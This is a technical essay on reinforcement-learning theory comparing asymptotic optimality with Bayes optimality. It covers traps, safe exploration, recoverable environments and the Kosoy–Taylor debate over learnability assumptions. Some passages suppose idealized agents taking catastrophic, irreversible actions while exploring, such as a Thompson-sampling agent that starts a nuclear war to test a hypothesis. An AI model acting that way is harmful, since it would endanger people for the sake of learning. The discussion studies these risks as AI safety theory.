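In practice, an agent might keep exploring even after it has found a heaven. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues consider most interesting, explore in a way that makes them try everything infinitely often, whether or not they have access to a heaven. The no-heaven assumption is needed for the claim about every possible asymptotically optimal agent, including ones that nobody has designed yet.

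### A theorem without a date

The theorem concerns an infinite life, and n in the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is the number of attempts, not the number of time steps. For ε = 0.01, 500 attempts bring the chance of survival below 1 percent. If the agent makes an attempt every thousand steps, it reaches 500 attempts after half a million steps. If it makes attempts only at steps that are powers of two, the 500th comes at a step number with 151 digits.

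Suppose the agent makes the attempt at step t with probability 1/t. It has about an 87 percent chance of surviving the first million steps and an 81 percent chance of surviving the first billion. The chance falls to one half only around step 10³⁰. The agent is still certain to be destroyed eventually, but no machine would last long enough for this to matter.

Asymptotic optimality also does not require an agent to begin dangerous experiments early. A designer could give the agent a perfectly cautious policy for its entire working life and schedule those experiments for afterwards, in which case it would not be reckless in any way that mattered to its owners.

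However, the agent's good behaviour would then come entirely from the cautious policy, because the guarantee of asymptotic optimality would begin only after the machine had been scrapped. Lattimore and Hutter concede that, although asymptotic behaviour is mathematically pleasant, in practice we usually care about what an agent does sooner. The danger and the benefit both arise in the limit, so anyone who dismisses the theorem because it sets no date has the same reason to dismiss the standard.

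Particular agents, however, do explore on a definite schedule. Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in mazes of 10 × 10 tiles. Each tile had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into the traps. Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, did better than all three.

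This was a severe test, because with a trap on every fifth tile, almost any agent that explores would soon hit one. The agents could also plan only six steps ahead. The comparison didn't include a plain Bayes-optimal planner, so it can't show whether Bayes optimality would have been any safer.

### Would it be better to aim for Bayes optimality?

In an exchange about why the paper doesn't recommend Bayes optimality, Cohen's main reservation is that a Bayes-optimal agent explores only as much as its prior happens to dictate. The paper instead calls for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents.

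Cohen doesn't see parenting and Bayes optimality as rivals, because in the simplest version of parenting the child is a Bayes-optimal agent. The parent can steer the child toward situations where learning conflicts less with staying safe.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that, without such help, AIXI's prior may keep it out of traps or lead it into them.

An experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) shows how much the prior can matter. The agents faced a two-armed bandit, and in risky worlds the high-reward arm was a trap. One agent was an ordinary Bayesian that always took the action it thought best. Another assigned no probability to whether its world was safe or risky, and planned for the worse case.

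When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior reflected this, the two agents behaved almost identically. When its prior wrongly implied that most worlds were safe, the Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm repeatedly, with frequent catastrophes. Its safety therefore depended on how accurate its prior was. The cautious agent didn't rely on the prior in this way, but its regret was substantially higher in relatively safe worlds, where it gave up reward to avoid dangers that weren't real. This is a toy problem, but the results support Cohen's answer.

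Another participant in the discussion asks whether any guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality is still useful and doesn't lead back to maximizing expected utility. Cohen doesn't think there is a good answer, and offers only the paper's result about matching a mentor. The participant then explains that such a guarantee is hard to find because asking for a policy that does well across a range of environments, weighted by how seriously we take them, already amounts to maximizing expected utility. The weights let an agent leave some things untried, but they also make its behaviour depend on the prior.

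### Exploration that is known to be safe

Cohen says, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen thinks a person or some other trusted entity should explore for the agent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for an AI alignment newsletter, partly agrees. In Shah's view, an agent that must never violate a constraint, even while learning, needs a mentor who already satisfies it.

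But Shah thinks that some exploration is safe even without one. Once an agent has a good model of the world, it can seek out things that it is uncertain about but confident will do no permanent harm. Shah often tries new foods, for example, unsure whether they will taste good but quite confident that they won't be poisonous.

This accurately describes how sensible people explore, and it doesn't contradict the theorem. An agent that explored only in this way would never try the doubtful mushrooms. It would therefore not be asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, since in one of them the next mushroom leads to heaven. Shah's proposal amounts to giving up asymptotic optimality for safety.

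It also differs from Bayes optimality, which weighs danger against expected reward but doesn't forbid it. Suppose an agent's usual meal is worth ½ at every step. A new dish has a 30 percent chance of being worth 0.9 and is otherwise worth 0.2, in which case the agent goes back to its usual meal. With γ = 0.9, trying the dish has an expected value of about 0.6, so a Bayes-optimal agent tries it. It would do so even if the dish had a 16 percent chance of being deadly, with zero reward from then on, whereas Shah's explorer would refuse.

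The remaining question is where the confidence comes from. People are confident about unfamiliar food because they bought it in a shop, and because other people ate it first and the rest learned from those who fell ill. An agent that starts from nothing has no such record. Its model may be accurate about everything it has done, but its prediction of whether something new is harmless depends on how the model generalizes, and so again on the prior.

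## Where the two standards agree

In some classes of environments, every Bayes-optimal agent is also asymptotically optimal, whatever positive weights its prior gives to the environments in the class. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, from *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, gives a condition under which this holds.

### The self-optimizing theorem

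Let a Bayes-optimal agent with a prior over a class M act in some environment μ in M, and write hₜ for its history before step t. Suppose there are policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on such that, for every environment ν in M,

V*(ν | hₜ) − V(πₜ, ν | hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

Then the Bayes-optimal agent's gap in μ also goes to zero. If the condition holds whichever member of M is the true environment, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in M.

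The policy πₜ takes over from the agent at step t. It can use the history but does not depend on which environment is the true one, and it must do almost as well as possible from then on in every environment in the class. The policies for different steps need not follow a common plan. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a Bayesian agent cannot succeed where no agent could, and Hutter showed that this one is also sufficient.

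The proof compares shortfalls. Write D(π, ν) for the value that a policy π gives up in ν after the history hₜ, and π_ξ for the Bayes-optimal policy. Then

w(μ | hₜ) · D(π_ξ, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν | hₜ) · D(π_ξ, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν | hₜ) · D(πₜ, ν).

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the first sum and no term is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest posterior-weighted value, and therefore the smallest posterior-weighted shortfall. The last sum goes to zero because every shortfall in it goes to zero by assumption and the posterior weights converge.

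To conclude that D(π_ξ, μ) goes to zero, we have to divide by w(μ | hₜ), the posterior weight of the true environment, which works only if that weight doesn't go to zero. Suppose the button pays out with probability 0.8 in the true environment and 0.4 in a rival, and the two have equal prior weights. One divided by the true environment's weight starts at 2, then falls to 1.5 after a payout or rises to 4 after a failure. Its average after one press is 0.8 · 1.5 + 0.2 · 4 = 2, the same as before. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average converges to a finite number with probability 1, so the true environment's weight stays above some positive level. The chance that the weight ever falls below a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent.

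The same division shows how much an agent can lose by having a poor prior. In Hutter's version for finite lifetimes, if some policy comes within Δ of the optimum in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within Δ/w(μ) of the optimum in environment μ, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. With a weight of 1/10, its loss is at most 10Δ. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is useless for any realistic lifetime.

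### Whose histories?

Leike writes that this theorem has caused great confusion because the original statement wasn't explicit about how the histories arise. The theorem's condition concerns the histories that AIXI produces. Inq is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but it succeeds on its own histories, which contain the results of its experiments. Inq's success therefore doesn't imply that AIXI is asymptotically optimal in all these environments, and Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI is not.

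Suppose AIXI settles on an action that gives a reward of ½ and never takes action 1 again. Its history is then compatible with an environment where action 1 now leads to heaven, and with another where that action now leads to hell. A substitute would have to take action 1 promptly to do well in the first environment and avoid it to do well in the second. AIXI can never tell from its history which environment it is in, so the condition fails for the class of all computable environments.

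The theorem implies that if Inq has acted for long enough and AIXI then takes over with Inq's history as its data, AIXI's value at that moment is close to the optimum, whatever universal prior it uses. This suggests building an agent that explores first and then switches to the Bayes-optimal policy. Leike considers such an agent and points out that it can't tell when to switch, because checking whether its value is close enough to the optimum would require knowing the true environment. Operators who supply exploratory data to overcome a dogmatic prior have the same difficulty, because some amount of data is always enough but they can't tell how much.

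### Why the horizon has to grow

The condition does hold for an important class of simpler environments. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept, called the state, and the latest action. Hutter's theorem covers any countable class of such processes with finitely many states, provided they are ergodic and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. (By "ergodic" Hutter means only that some policy keeps visiting every state, so a town where drivers can always turn round qualifies.)

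Here a substitute can ignore the agent's history. It acts at random for a while, estimates how each action changes the state, and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were correct. Its random actions can't cut it off from any state. The number of random steps it needs for a given accuracy doesn't depend on when it starts, so under a growing horizon the reward lost during those steps eventually becomes negligible. With the discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)), 100 random steps carry about 1 percent of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and about 0.01 percent at step 1,000,000. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, they carry 99.997 percent whenever they start.

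For an agent that lives for m steps and doesn't discount, Hutter lets the random phase last about m^(2/3) steps. In a life of a million steps, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of the total, and leaves estimation errors of roughly 1 percent. The average loss per step shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3).

Without a growing horizon, the two standards can disagree even in a bandit, which has no traps and only one state. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of ½. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 if it is good and 1/3 if it is bad, and otherwise gives 0. The agent initially considers the two cases equally likely and discounts with γ = 0.9.

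A Bayes-optimal agent starts with B. If the first pull returns 0, its probability that B is good drops to 1/3, and it expects only 0.44 from the next pull. It pulls B again because the information might be worth more than the loss. Once it has seen two more 0s than 1s, the probability is down to 1/5 and the information is no longer worth the expected loss. The agent then switches to A and never goes back, because pulling A gives it no information about B.

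If B is good, the count of 1s tends to run ahead of the count of 0s, but an unlucky stretch can still end the trial. The chance that the 0s ever lead by two is (½)², or 25 percent. In a quarter of cases, therefore, the agent collects ½ forever when it could have had 2/3. More patience makes this less likely but not impossible:

| Discount factor γ | Agent abandons B when the 0s lead by | Chance of abandoning a good B |
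|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.4% |

This agent has no dogmatic prior. Its beliefs are sensible and it uses all its evidence correctly.

Statisticians and economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild proved in 1974 that it occurs in two-armed bandits, and Brezzi and Lai generalized the result in 2000. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cautions against attributing incomplete learning to the Gittins index, the standard method for finding Bayes-optimal play in discounted bandits. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding undiscounted rule does learn completely.

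Passing the data to a successor doesn't help either if every successor is equally short-sighted. In the model of *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), a new agent arrives for each episode of m rounds, sees the data so far, and plays the Bayes-optimal policy for its own episode. Exploration carries a small penalty, and agents may skip rounds. For essentially every problem instance and any fixed m, learning fails with positive probability.

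A growing horizon removes this failure because resolving an old uncertainty eventually becomes worthwhile. In the two-button example, A always gives ½ and B always gives either 0 or 1. If the agent assigns probability p = 1/20 to B giving 1, then with γ = 0.9 it never tries B, because p is below the threshold of 1/11. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), a single lost reward matters less and less compared with all future rewards, and the Bayes-optimal agent tries B at about step 36. In general, it first tries B at about step 2/p, so a probability of one in a million only delays the first try to about step two million.

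So for this class, the objection that Bayes optimality lets almost any behaviour count as optimal no longer applies in the limit, because the prior affects how long the agent takes to learn but not whether it learns.

In an ergodic process with finitely many states, the amount of exploration needed is fixed, so over a longer horizon the reward lost to exploring is a smaller share of the total. Lattimore and Hutter found the opposite for the class of all computable environments, where a longer horizon increases the reward lost to exploring.

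The result has two limitations. First, the horizon is part of the agent's preferences, so lengthening it changes what the agent wants rather than improving how it gets it. Second, the prior must be confined to the class, because the agent has to believe that mistakes are reversible, not just live in an environment where they are. AIXI in an ergodic process still considers environments with traps, so a dogmatic prior can still mislead it.

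### Recoverable environments

Leike uses a condition on a single environment to connect asymptotic optimality with regret, the reward lost by comparison with the policy that was best from the start. An environment μ is recoverable if

max over π of | E[V*(μ | hₜ) | π*] − E[V*(μ | hₜ) | π] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where π* is the optimal policy in μ. The first term is the value attainable at step t by an agent that has acted optimally so far. The second is the value attainable by one that has followed π, however bad, and now switches to the optimal policy. In a recoverable environment, it eventually makes almost no difference which of the two agents one is.

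Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting as well as on the environment. For example, a household robot earns 1 per step upstairs and nothing in the cellar, and needs ten steps to climb back. With γ = 0.9, being in the cellar loses it 65 percent of the attainable value, no matter how long it has been running. The environment is therefore not recoverable, even though the robot can always get out. If the horizon grows over time, the same ten steps matter less the later they occur. With the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, the robot loses about 5 percent of the attainable value at step 10,000 and 0.5 percent at step 1,000,000. Bandits are recoverable under any discounting, because no pull changes what later pulls can earn.

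Leike's theorem says that if μ is recoverable and a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there, the policy's regret is sublinear. The discounting must satisfy three conditions:

- Every weight is positive. The agent wouldn't care what happened at a step with weight zero, and could lose any amount of reward there.
- The weights never increase. If they swung up and down, the agent might shift its losses to the steps with low weight, which count fully toward regret.
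- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise the agent might spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

The proof has to get from discounted value, measured from wherever the agent has ended up, to undiscounted reward, measured from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality in mean implies that the agent eventually does about as well as possible from its own position. Recoverability implies that this position is eventually about as good as any rival's. Together they imply that, from some step t₀ on, no rival's discounted future reward exceeds the agent's by more than ε in expectation. Leike then shows that the regret over m steps is at most

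t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at step m for the tolerance ε. Suppose that ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, and that the weights are e^(−√t)/√t. At step 1,000,000 the horizon is about 9,200 steps, so the regret is at most about 29,300, or 2.9 percent of a million. As m grows, the bound falls toward 1 percent, and the same argument works for any smaller ε.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in that class if the discounting meets the three conditions. Without recoverability, even the optimal policy for a known environment can have linear regret. For example, a short-sighted agent may give up all later reward for ten good steps.

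A Bayes-optimal agent can fail to be asymptotically optimal even in a recoverable environment. The bandit with arms A and B is recoverable, but when B is good, the agent with γ = 0.9 has a one-in-four chance of losing 1/6 of a reward per step forever, so its expected regret grows linearly. With the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, the conditions of Hutter's theorem and Leike's theorem both hold. In an ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states, an agent that uses these weights and is Bayes-optimal over a class of such processes is also asymptotically optimal and has sublinear regret.

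### A double guarantee in the limit

Kim and Lee proved two guarantees for AIQI, the agent that predicts its own future reward directly and sometimes acts at random. For a chosen tolerance ε, its gap in the true environment is eventually at most ε. It is also eventually ε-Bayes-optimal, meaning that

V*(ξ | hₜ) − V(π, ξ | hₜ)

is eventually at most ε, for any mixture ξ over the same class of environments.

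The second guarantee follows from the first, so meeting both does not reconcile the two standards. Kim and Lee prove that any agent whose gap eventually stays below ε in every environment of a class is also eventually ε-Bayes-optimal under every prior over that class. The argument is much like Hutter's proof. The agent's shortfall in the mixture is at most the posterior-weighted average of its shortfalls in the individual environments, and these are eventually small in the environments that retain posterior weight. Inq is therefore also eventually ε-Bayes-optimal under every such prior, for every ε.

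The two standards agree even under a dogmatic prior, which assigns high probability to the prediction that departing from a particular policy leads to hell, where reward is zero forever. AIQI's random actions eventually depart from that policy. If the prediction was false, the next positive reward refutes it. If it was true, the agent is in hell, where no policy does better than any other. In both cases the agent ends up close to Bayes-optimal.

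As this example suggests, Bayes optimality in the limit lacks much of what makes the original standard attractive. It doesn't require the agent to weigh a danger before first encountering it, and it allows any finite number of wasted steps. The converse is false, because the bandit agent that has given up on a good arm is exactly Bayes-optimal at every step, yet its gap stays at 1/6 forever.

The proof for AIQI also rests on a "grain of truth" condition. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIQI can meet the guarantee by predicting the discounted sum of its next 66 rewards, rounded down to a multiple of 1/1,000. It does this by weighing many candidate predictors against its experience. The condition is that these candidates include the correct one, which gives for every history and action

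the probability of each possible sum, if AIQI itself goes on acting in the true environment.

This is circular, because the choice of candidates also affects how AIQI acts. Kim and Lee avoid the circularity with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may consult the device. It can answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. If the candidates are all the predictors computable with such an oracle, and the environment is also computable with it, the correct predictor is among them.

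The guarantee also holds only for discounting with a bounded horizon, such as geometric discounting. Hutter's result for ergodic processes requires the horizon to grow without limit, so the two positive results apply to agents with different preferences.

AIQI differs from AIXI most clearly when it has to learn from someone else's history. By Hutter's theorem, if some policy can approach the optimum on such a history in every environment of the class, then the Bayes-optimal policy can too. Kim and Lee prove that the same is not always true of AIQI.

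A simplified version of the counterexample is a lock that takes two digits. Entering 1 twice earns a reward of 1. Entering 1 and then another digit earns nothing, and starting with any other digit earns 0.3. Suppose the previous user chose the first digit at random and, after a 1, entered the second 1 only 15 percent of the time. In the record of this user's attempts, starting with 1 earned 0.15 on average and starting with any other digit earned 0.3. AIQI predicts returns from this record, so apart from its occasional random actions it avoids starting with 1, however long the record is. An agent with a model of the lock would see that it can enter the second 1 itself.

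When AIQI operates the lock from the beginning, it avoids this error. Its random actions sometimes produce a first 1, and it learns that the best next action is another 1. Once it reliably completes the pair, the returns it records for starting with 1 rise, and it begins to choose 1 first on purpose.

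## Can an assumption about the world rescue an objective standard?

No agent can keep its regret low in every computable environment, because some of them contain traps. Hutter's and Leike's positive results avoid this problem by considering only environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Perhaps we could generalize this approach by assuming something about the world that excludes the worst environments, then demanding good performance in all the others. The AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Jessica Taylor argued about this in the discussion of Kosoy's 2018 research agenda. Kosoy wanted to find the right assumption, while Taylor thought it was a mistake to demand good performance in all the remaining environments.

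### Two buttons and one minute

Kosoy's test case is a version of Hutter's choice between heaven and hell. An agent faces two buttons, A and B. One leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent can't find out which is which without pressing one. If it presses neither within a minute, it goes to hell.

Let X be the environment where A leads to heaven, and Y the one where B does. Suppose a policy presses A with probability a, presses B with probability b, and lets the minute run out with probability n. Counting reward from the end of the minute, the best policy for each environment has value 1, so the regrets are

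1 − a in X and 1 − b in Y.

Since a + b + n = 1, the two regrets add up to 1 + n. At least one is therefore ½ or more, however intelligent the agent is. A prior doesn't change this. An agent that gives X a weight of 0.9 will press A, which makes its average regret only 0.1, but its regret in Y is still 1.

### A limit in patience

Kosoy's standard requires an agent's regret to vanish as it becomes more patient. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanation of the theory behind Kosoy's programme, gives the definition. Write

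R(π, ν, γ) = V*(ν) − V(π, ν)

for the discounted regret of a policy π in an environment ν, with both values taken at the agent's first step and with discount factor γ. A class of environments is learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ such that, in every environment of the class, the regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The policy may depend on γ but not on the environment.

In the earlier pair of environments, one button always gives ½, and the other always gives 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. An agent that tries the uncertain button once and then keeps pressing the better one has a regret of (1 − γ)/2 if the uncertain button gives 0, and no regret if it gives 1. The larger regret is 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and 0.0005 when γ = 0.999. It approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, so this pair is learnable.

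With the panel, however, more patience doesn't help, because the consequences of the press are permanent. Suppose the minute lasts 60 steps and brings no reward. With γ = 0.999, those steps carry only 6 percent of the total weight, and any policy still has regret of at least 0.47 in X or in Y. As γ approaches 1, this bound rises to ½. X and Y therefore cannot both belong to one learnable class, although each is learnable by itself. For a class that contains only X, pressing A is a perfect learning policy.

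Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, keeps γ fixed and follows a single agent as it gets older. Kosoy's limit compares a series of ever more patient agents and judges each of them over its whole life. The two standards disagree in both directions:

- An agent that presses the wrong button is asymptotically optimal from then on, because nobody can do better in hell. Under Kosoy's limit, the loss counts in full.
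- A Bayes-optimal gambler with γ = 0.9 abandons a good arm in a quarter of cases, so it is not asymptotically optimal. With γ = 0.999 the figure is 0.4 percent, and it goes on falling toward zero, so the same kind of gambler meets Kosoy's standard.

Kosoy chose this limit partly because Taylor had objected that a guarantee about the distant future gives up most of the utility. Kosoy's definition counts the reward that an agent loses early in its life, but it gives no guarantee for any particular γ, so researchers in this field try to prove how fast the regret falls.

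There is little to dispute within a learnable class. If the class is countable and the prior gives every environment in it some weight, the Bayes-optimal policies also learn the class. The proof divides by the true environment's prior weight, as in Hutter's result for finite lifetimes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* lists some learnable classes, including all classes of bandits and all classes of finite environments in which the agent can reach any state from any other. For countable classes, *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies traps as the source of difficulty when an agent has to learn by acting. Kosoy and Taylor disagree about what to do when traps are present.

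### Taylor's answer is to keep both worlds

Kosoy asked what sort of assumption would rule out X, Y or both. Taylor replied that we should rule out neither, because an agent may face such a panel, and a theory that excludes it would not help the agent there. Taylor would give up asymptotic optimality and have the agent maximize expected utility under a fixed prior, much as AIXI does. This agent presses whichever button it thinks is more likely to lead to heaven.

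Taylor's first premise is that our world contains irreversible choices on the scale of whole civilizations, and that people handle them by thinking ahead. Nobody could learn by trial and error how to prevent a nuclear war, for example. The second premise is that an agent with a guarantee of eventual optimality has to test possibilities that a sensible agent would leave alone. Taylor concluded that no such agent would both be useful and have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes. The guarantee may be fine for bounded problems, but not for steering a civilization.

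Kosoy objected that learning algorithms need not be so crude. An agent using Thompson sampling, for instance, keeps track of its beliefs and doesn't try what it already knows to be bad. Taylor replied with a case in which the agent is not quite sure. Suppose it has 5 percent credence that a nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Thompson sampling acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to the agent's credence, so the agent has a 5 percent chance of starting a war in each learning period. If its credence doesn't change, the chance that it has started one exceeds one half after 14 periods.

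A Bayes-optimal agent with the same credence would start a war only if it thought the possible benefit was more than 19 times the possible harm. This supports Taylor's case against sampling. It also shows how much Taylor's alternative depends on the agent having sensible credences and values.

### An optimistic prior

Kosoy suggested that a learning agent would discard the hypothesis in favour of war before acting on it. The idea relies on a modified prior that gives less weight to environments where the agent would do badly:

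w(ν) = w₀(ν) · exp(−β · Rν) / Z

Here w₀ is an ordinary universal prior, Rν is the regret in ν of the policy that is Bayes-optimal under w, β sets the strength of the effect, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. The new prior w appears on both sides, because it determines the policy and the policy determines the regret. A solution is a prior that is consistent with the behaviour it produces. (In Kosoy's version, the policy also makes occasional errors, which the examples below leave out.)

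Suppose that β = 5 and that the agent loses everything if it makes the wrong decision about war, whichever hypothesis is true. In one solution, the agent keeps the peace, so its regret is 1 if war is beneficial and 0 otherwise. The weight of the hypothesis in favour of war then drops from 5 percent to about 0.035 percent, and Thompson sampling would select it about once in 2,800 draws. In another solution, that hypothesis has a weight of 89 percent and the agent starts a war. Kosoy mentions that one might accept only the most efficient solutions, which would exclude the second.

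If A and B start with equal weight at the panel, that rule selects the solutions with the least regret, in which the agent is 99.3 percent sure that whichever button it is about to press leads to heaven. Taylor called the proposal a hack. It makes the agent expect the world to be favorable to it in general, when our knowledge of physics gives us reason to expect only specific kinds of help. The panel example shows this problem, because the agent becomes nearly certain without any evidence.

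### What a good prior leaves unexplained

Kosoy's case for a stronger standard begins with a fact about intelligence, which is that it works here. People worry that a hostile superintelligence would probably kill everyone in this universe, not just on average over many imaginary ones. Kosoy's later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), adds that natural selection shaped human beings for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. The argument runs roughly as follows:

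1. Intelligent agents do well in our particular world, including in situations unlike those that formed them.
2. Bayes optimality guarantees only a good average over the agent's prior.
3. A definition of intelligence as Bayes optimality therefore leaves this success unexplained.
4. An adequate definition would include some guarantee for each environment in a class that contains our world.
5. Traps make such a guarantee impossible for all environments at once, so the definition has to include an assumption about the world.

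The second step matters because Bayesian agents with simple priors can do very badly in particular worlds. Kosoy calls one way this happens "Bayesian paranoia". For example, an agent suspects that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. The hypothesis is simple, so a simplicity prior gives it noticeable weight, and if the agent never lifts the arm, it never gets evidence against the hypothesis.

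The suspicion needn't be strong. Suppose the agent's present life has value 0.5, and being able to use its left arm would raise this to 0.51. Lifting the arm is worthwhile only if (1 − q) · 0.51 is greater than 0.5, where q is the probability of hell. A suspicion of 2 percent is enough to keep the arm down forever. A dogmatic prior is designed to have this effect and uses much higher probabilities, but paranoia can also arise without anyone intending it.

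Kosoy suspects that rationality therefore includes some optimism. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, and there were few other ways to make progress. Serious worries of this kind came only with the atom bomb and later with particle colliders, when physicists knew enough to point to specific dangers. This is an attractive argument against paranoia, but the track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to count an experiment that had destroyed the world.

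### Where good priors come from

Taylor argued that a Bayesian agent's success need not be a coincidence. Suppose a simple agent design has an adjustable prior, and some simple prior makes an animal with this design do well in our world. Evolution tries many priors, and there are many simple ones to try, so it may well find that one. The animal would then succeed here without any guarantee that it would succeed in other worlds.

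Taylor later conceded part of Kosoy's point. Evolution can explain why animals have a good prior if one exists, but not why any simple prior should do well in our universe. An agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing the laws of physics, if they are simple enough. No similar argument applies to an agent with limited computing power, which may know the laws but be unable to work out their consequences.

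Kosoy expected evolution to produce a prior that is a compressed and imperfect summary of physics. Such a prior must be simple enough for evolution to find and must give the real world a high probability. It must also be approximately learnable, because otherwise an agent could assign a high probability to the truth and still perform badly.

Both then looked for features of the world that could make learning safe. Kosoy first suggested that humanity lives in a fairly favourable environment, where one person or a small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap. Taylor objected that people avoid some traps by thinking, and gave the example of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Handling them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that later generations can learn from earlier ones, and that governments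 seem to have acted on CFCs only after some damage was visible. People can't learn from damage in this way when they have to handle a danger correctly the first time.

In a more elaborate version of Kosoy's idea, evolution explores first, then humanity, then individuals or small groups, and each layer inherits what the previous one learned. This version assumes that every layer rarely falls into traps if it starts with the knowledge of the layers before it. For example, if the first learner falls into a trap at most once in a billion steps, it can explore for a million steps with at most a 0.1 percent risk, and the next, more powerful learner starts with what it learned. Taylor pointed out that most species have gone extinct, and that fully exploring our own layer would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that the assumption implies that by the time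 we can start a nuclear war, we have already learned enough to know that we shouldn't.

Taylor found this worth studying but doubted that our world satisfies the assumption, and proposed more specific regularities instead. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so what an agent learns in one place applies in another. Most effects of an action stay local and fade, often into heat. When a small change has large and predictable effects, as in a computer, someone has usually built the system and understands it. Small things can also model large ones, as a city can model a nation.

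These regularities explain much of why ordinary exploration is safe. A cook can ruin a sauce without endangering the kitchen. Kosoy summarized several of them in a single condition, that for humanity as a whole, the world is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much optimization power to it. Physics is not strictly reversible, but the sun supplies the energy to repair a great deal. The condition is plausible, but it fails where an objective guarantee would matter most, because a very capable agent can apply a lot of optimization power. Kosoy had speculated early on that the hypothesis of a favourable environment doesn't make our chances of surviving AI look good.

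### Ignorance or chance?

Taylor also objected that assuming no traps would exclude any world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since nobody can return from a high-entropy state to a low-entropy one. Kosoy replied that a trap, in the relevant sense, is an action that loses long-term value compared with the best alternative. If the universe ends in heat death whatever anyone does, no action is a trap, because none leads to less long-term value than another. For an agent with a fixed discount factor, the line between traps and other actions is less sharp, and a trap is any action that loses a substantial share of the value.

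This definition compares the agent with the best policy for its environment, so it matters what we count as the environment. Suppose there is only one panel instead of two possible ones, and after the agent presses a button, a fair coin inside the panel determines whether that button leads to heaven or hell. The agent's chances are the same as before. But now the best possible value is ½, and either button achieves it, so the regret is zero. There is no longer a trap under this definition, even though the agent still goes to hell half the time.

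In the first version, the agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In the second, it knows which world it is in, but that world involves chance. Bayes optimality is the same in both versions because it depends only on the mixture, which doesn't change. Regret and learnability depend on how we divide the mixture into separate environments. Kosoy concluded that whether something is a trap depends on how we split the prior into hypotheses, not on the prior as a whole.

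We can make an impossible demand easy to meet by reclassifying ignorance as chance, which is awkward for a standard that is supposed to be objective. If we reclassify all our ignorance, the class of environments contains only the mixture, and zero regret is the same as Bayes optimality.

The same choice matters even without traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game in which the agent must enter a password of zeros and ones. A wrong password sends it back to the beginning, so no mistake is permanent. With 20 digits, an agent that tries the possibilities one by one needs about half a million attempts on average, or ten million steps. Yet the game is simple to describe, and success is never more than about 20 steps away. Excluding traps therefore doesn't ensure that an agent learns simple environments quickly.

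As a remedy, Kosoy proposes treating the password as chance, because no reasoning can discover it. The agent would then only have to match a policy that doesn't know the password either. To apply this idea generally, Kosoy suggests separating the structured part of an environment's description from the random part, as researchers in algorithmic statistics do with strings of data. The agent would have to learn the structure of the lock but not the 20 random digits. That seems right for the password. But the identity of the good button at the panel is also a single random bit, and if it counted as chance, pressing either button would meet the standard.

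Kosoy noticed a related difficulty. Every learnable class satisfies the assumption that some basic policy avoids traps in all of the class's environments, because the learning algorithm is itself such a policy. The layered assumption, too, may amount to little more than assuming that the prior is learnable. To be substantial, the assumption has to restrict the basic policy further, for example by limiting how much computation it needs.

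### If the assumption is false

A guarantee for a class of worlds also doesn't cover worlds outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple example. An agent has a good action and a bad one, and believes that it faces a bandit, where each observation depends only on its latest action and chance. It takes the bad action as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks.

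In a bandit, the alternating pattern soon breaks. If the observations are like tosses of a fair coin, the agent takes the bad action only twice on average, so its regret vanishes as γ approaches 1. But it takes the bad action forever if the observations alternate forever. Enlarging the class doesn't remove the problem, because a policy can always have a similar weakness for some other regular pattern that every environment in the class makes very improbable.

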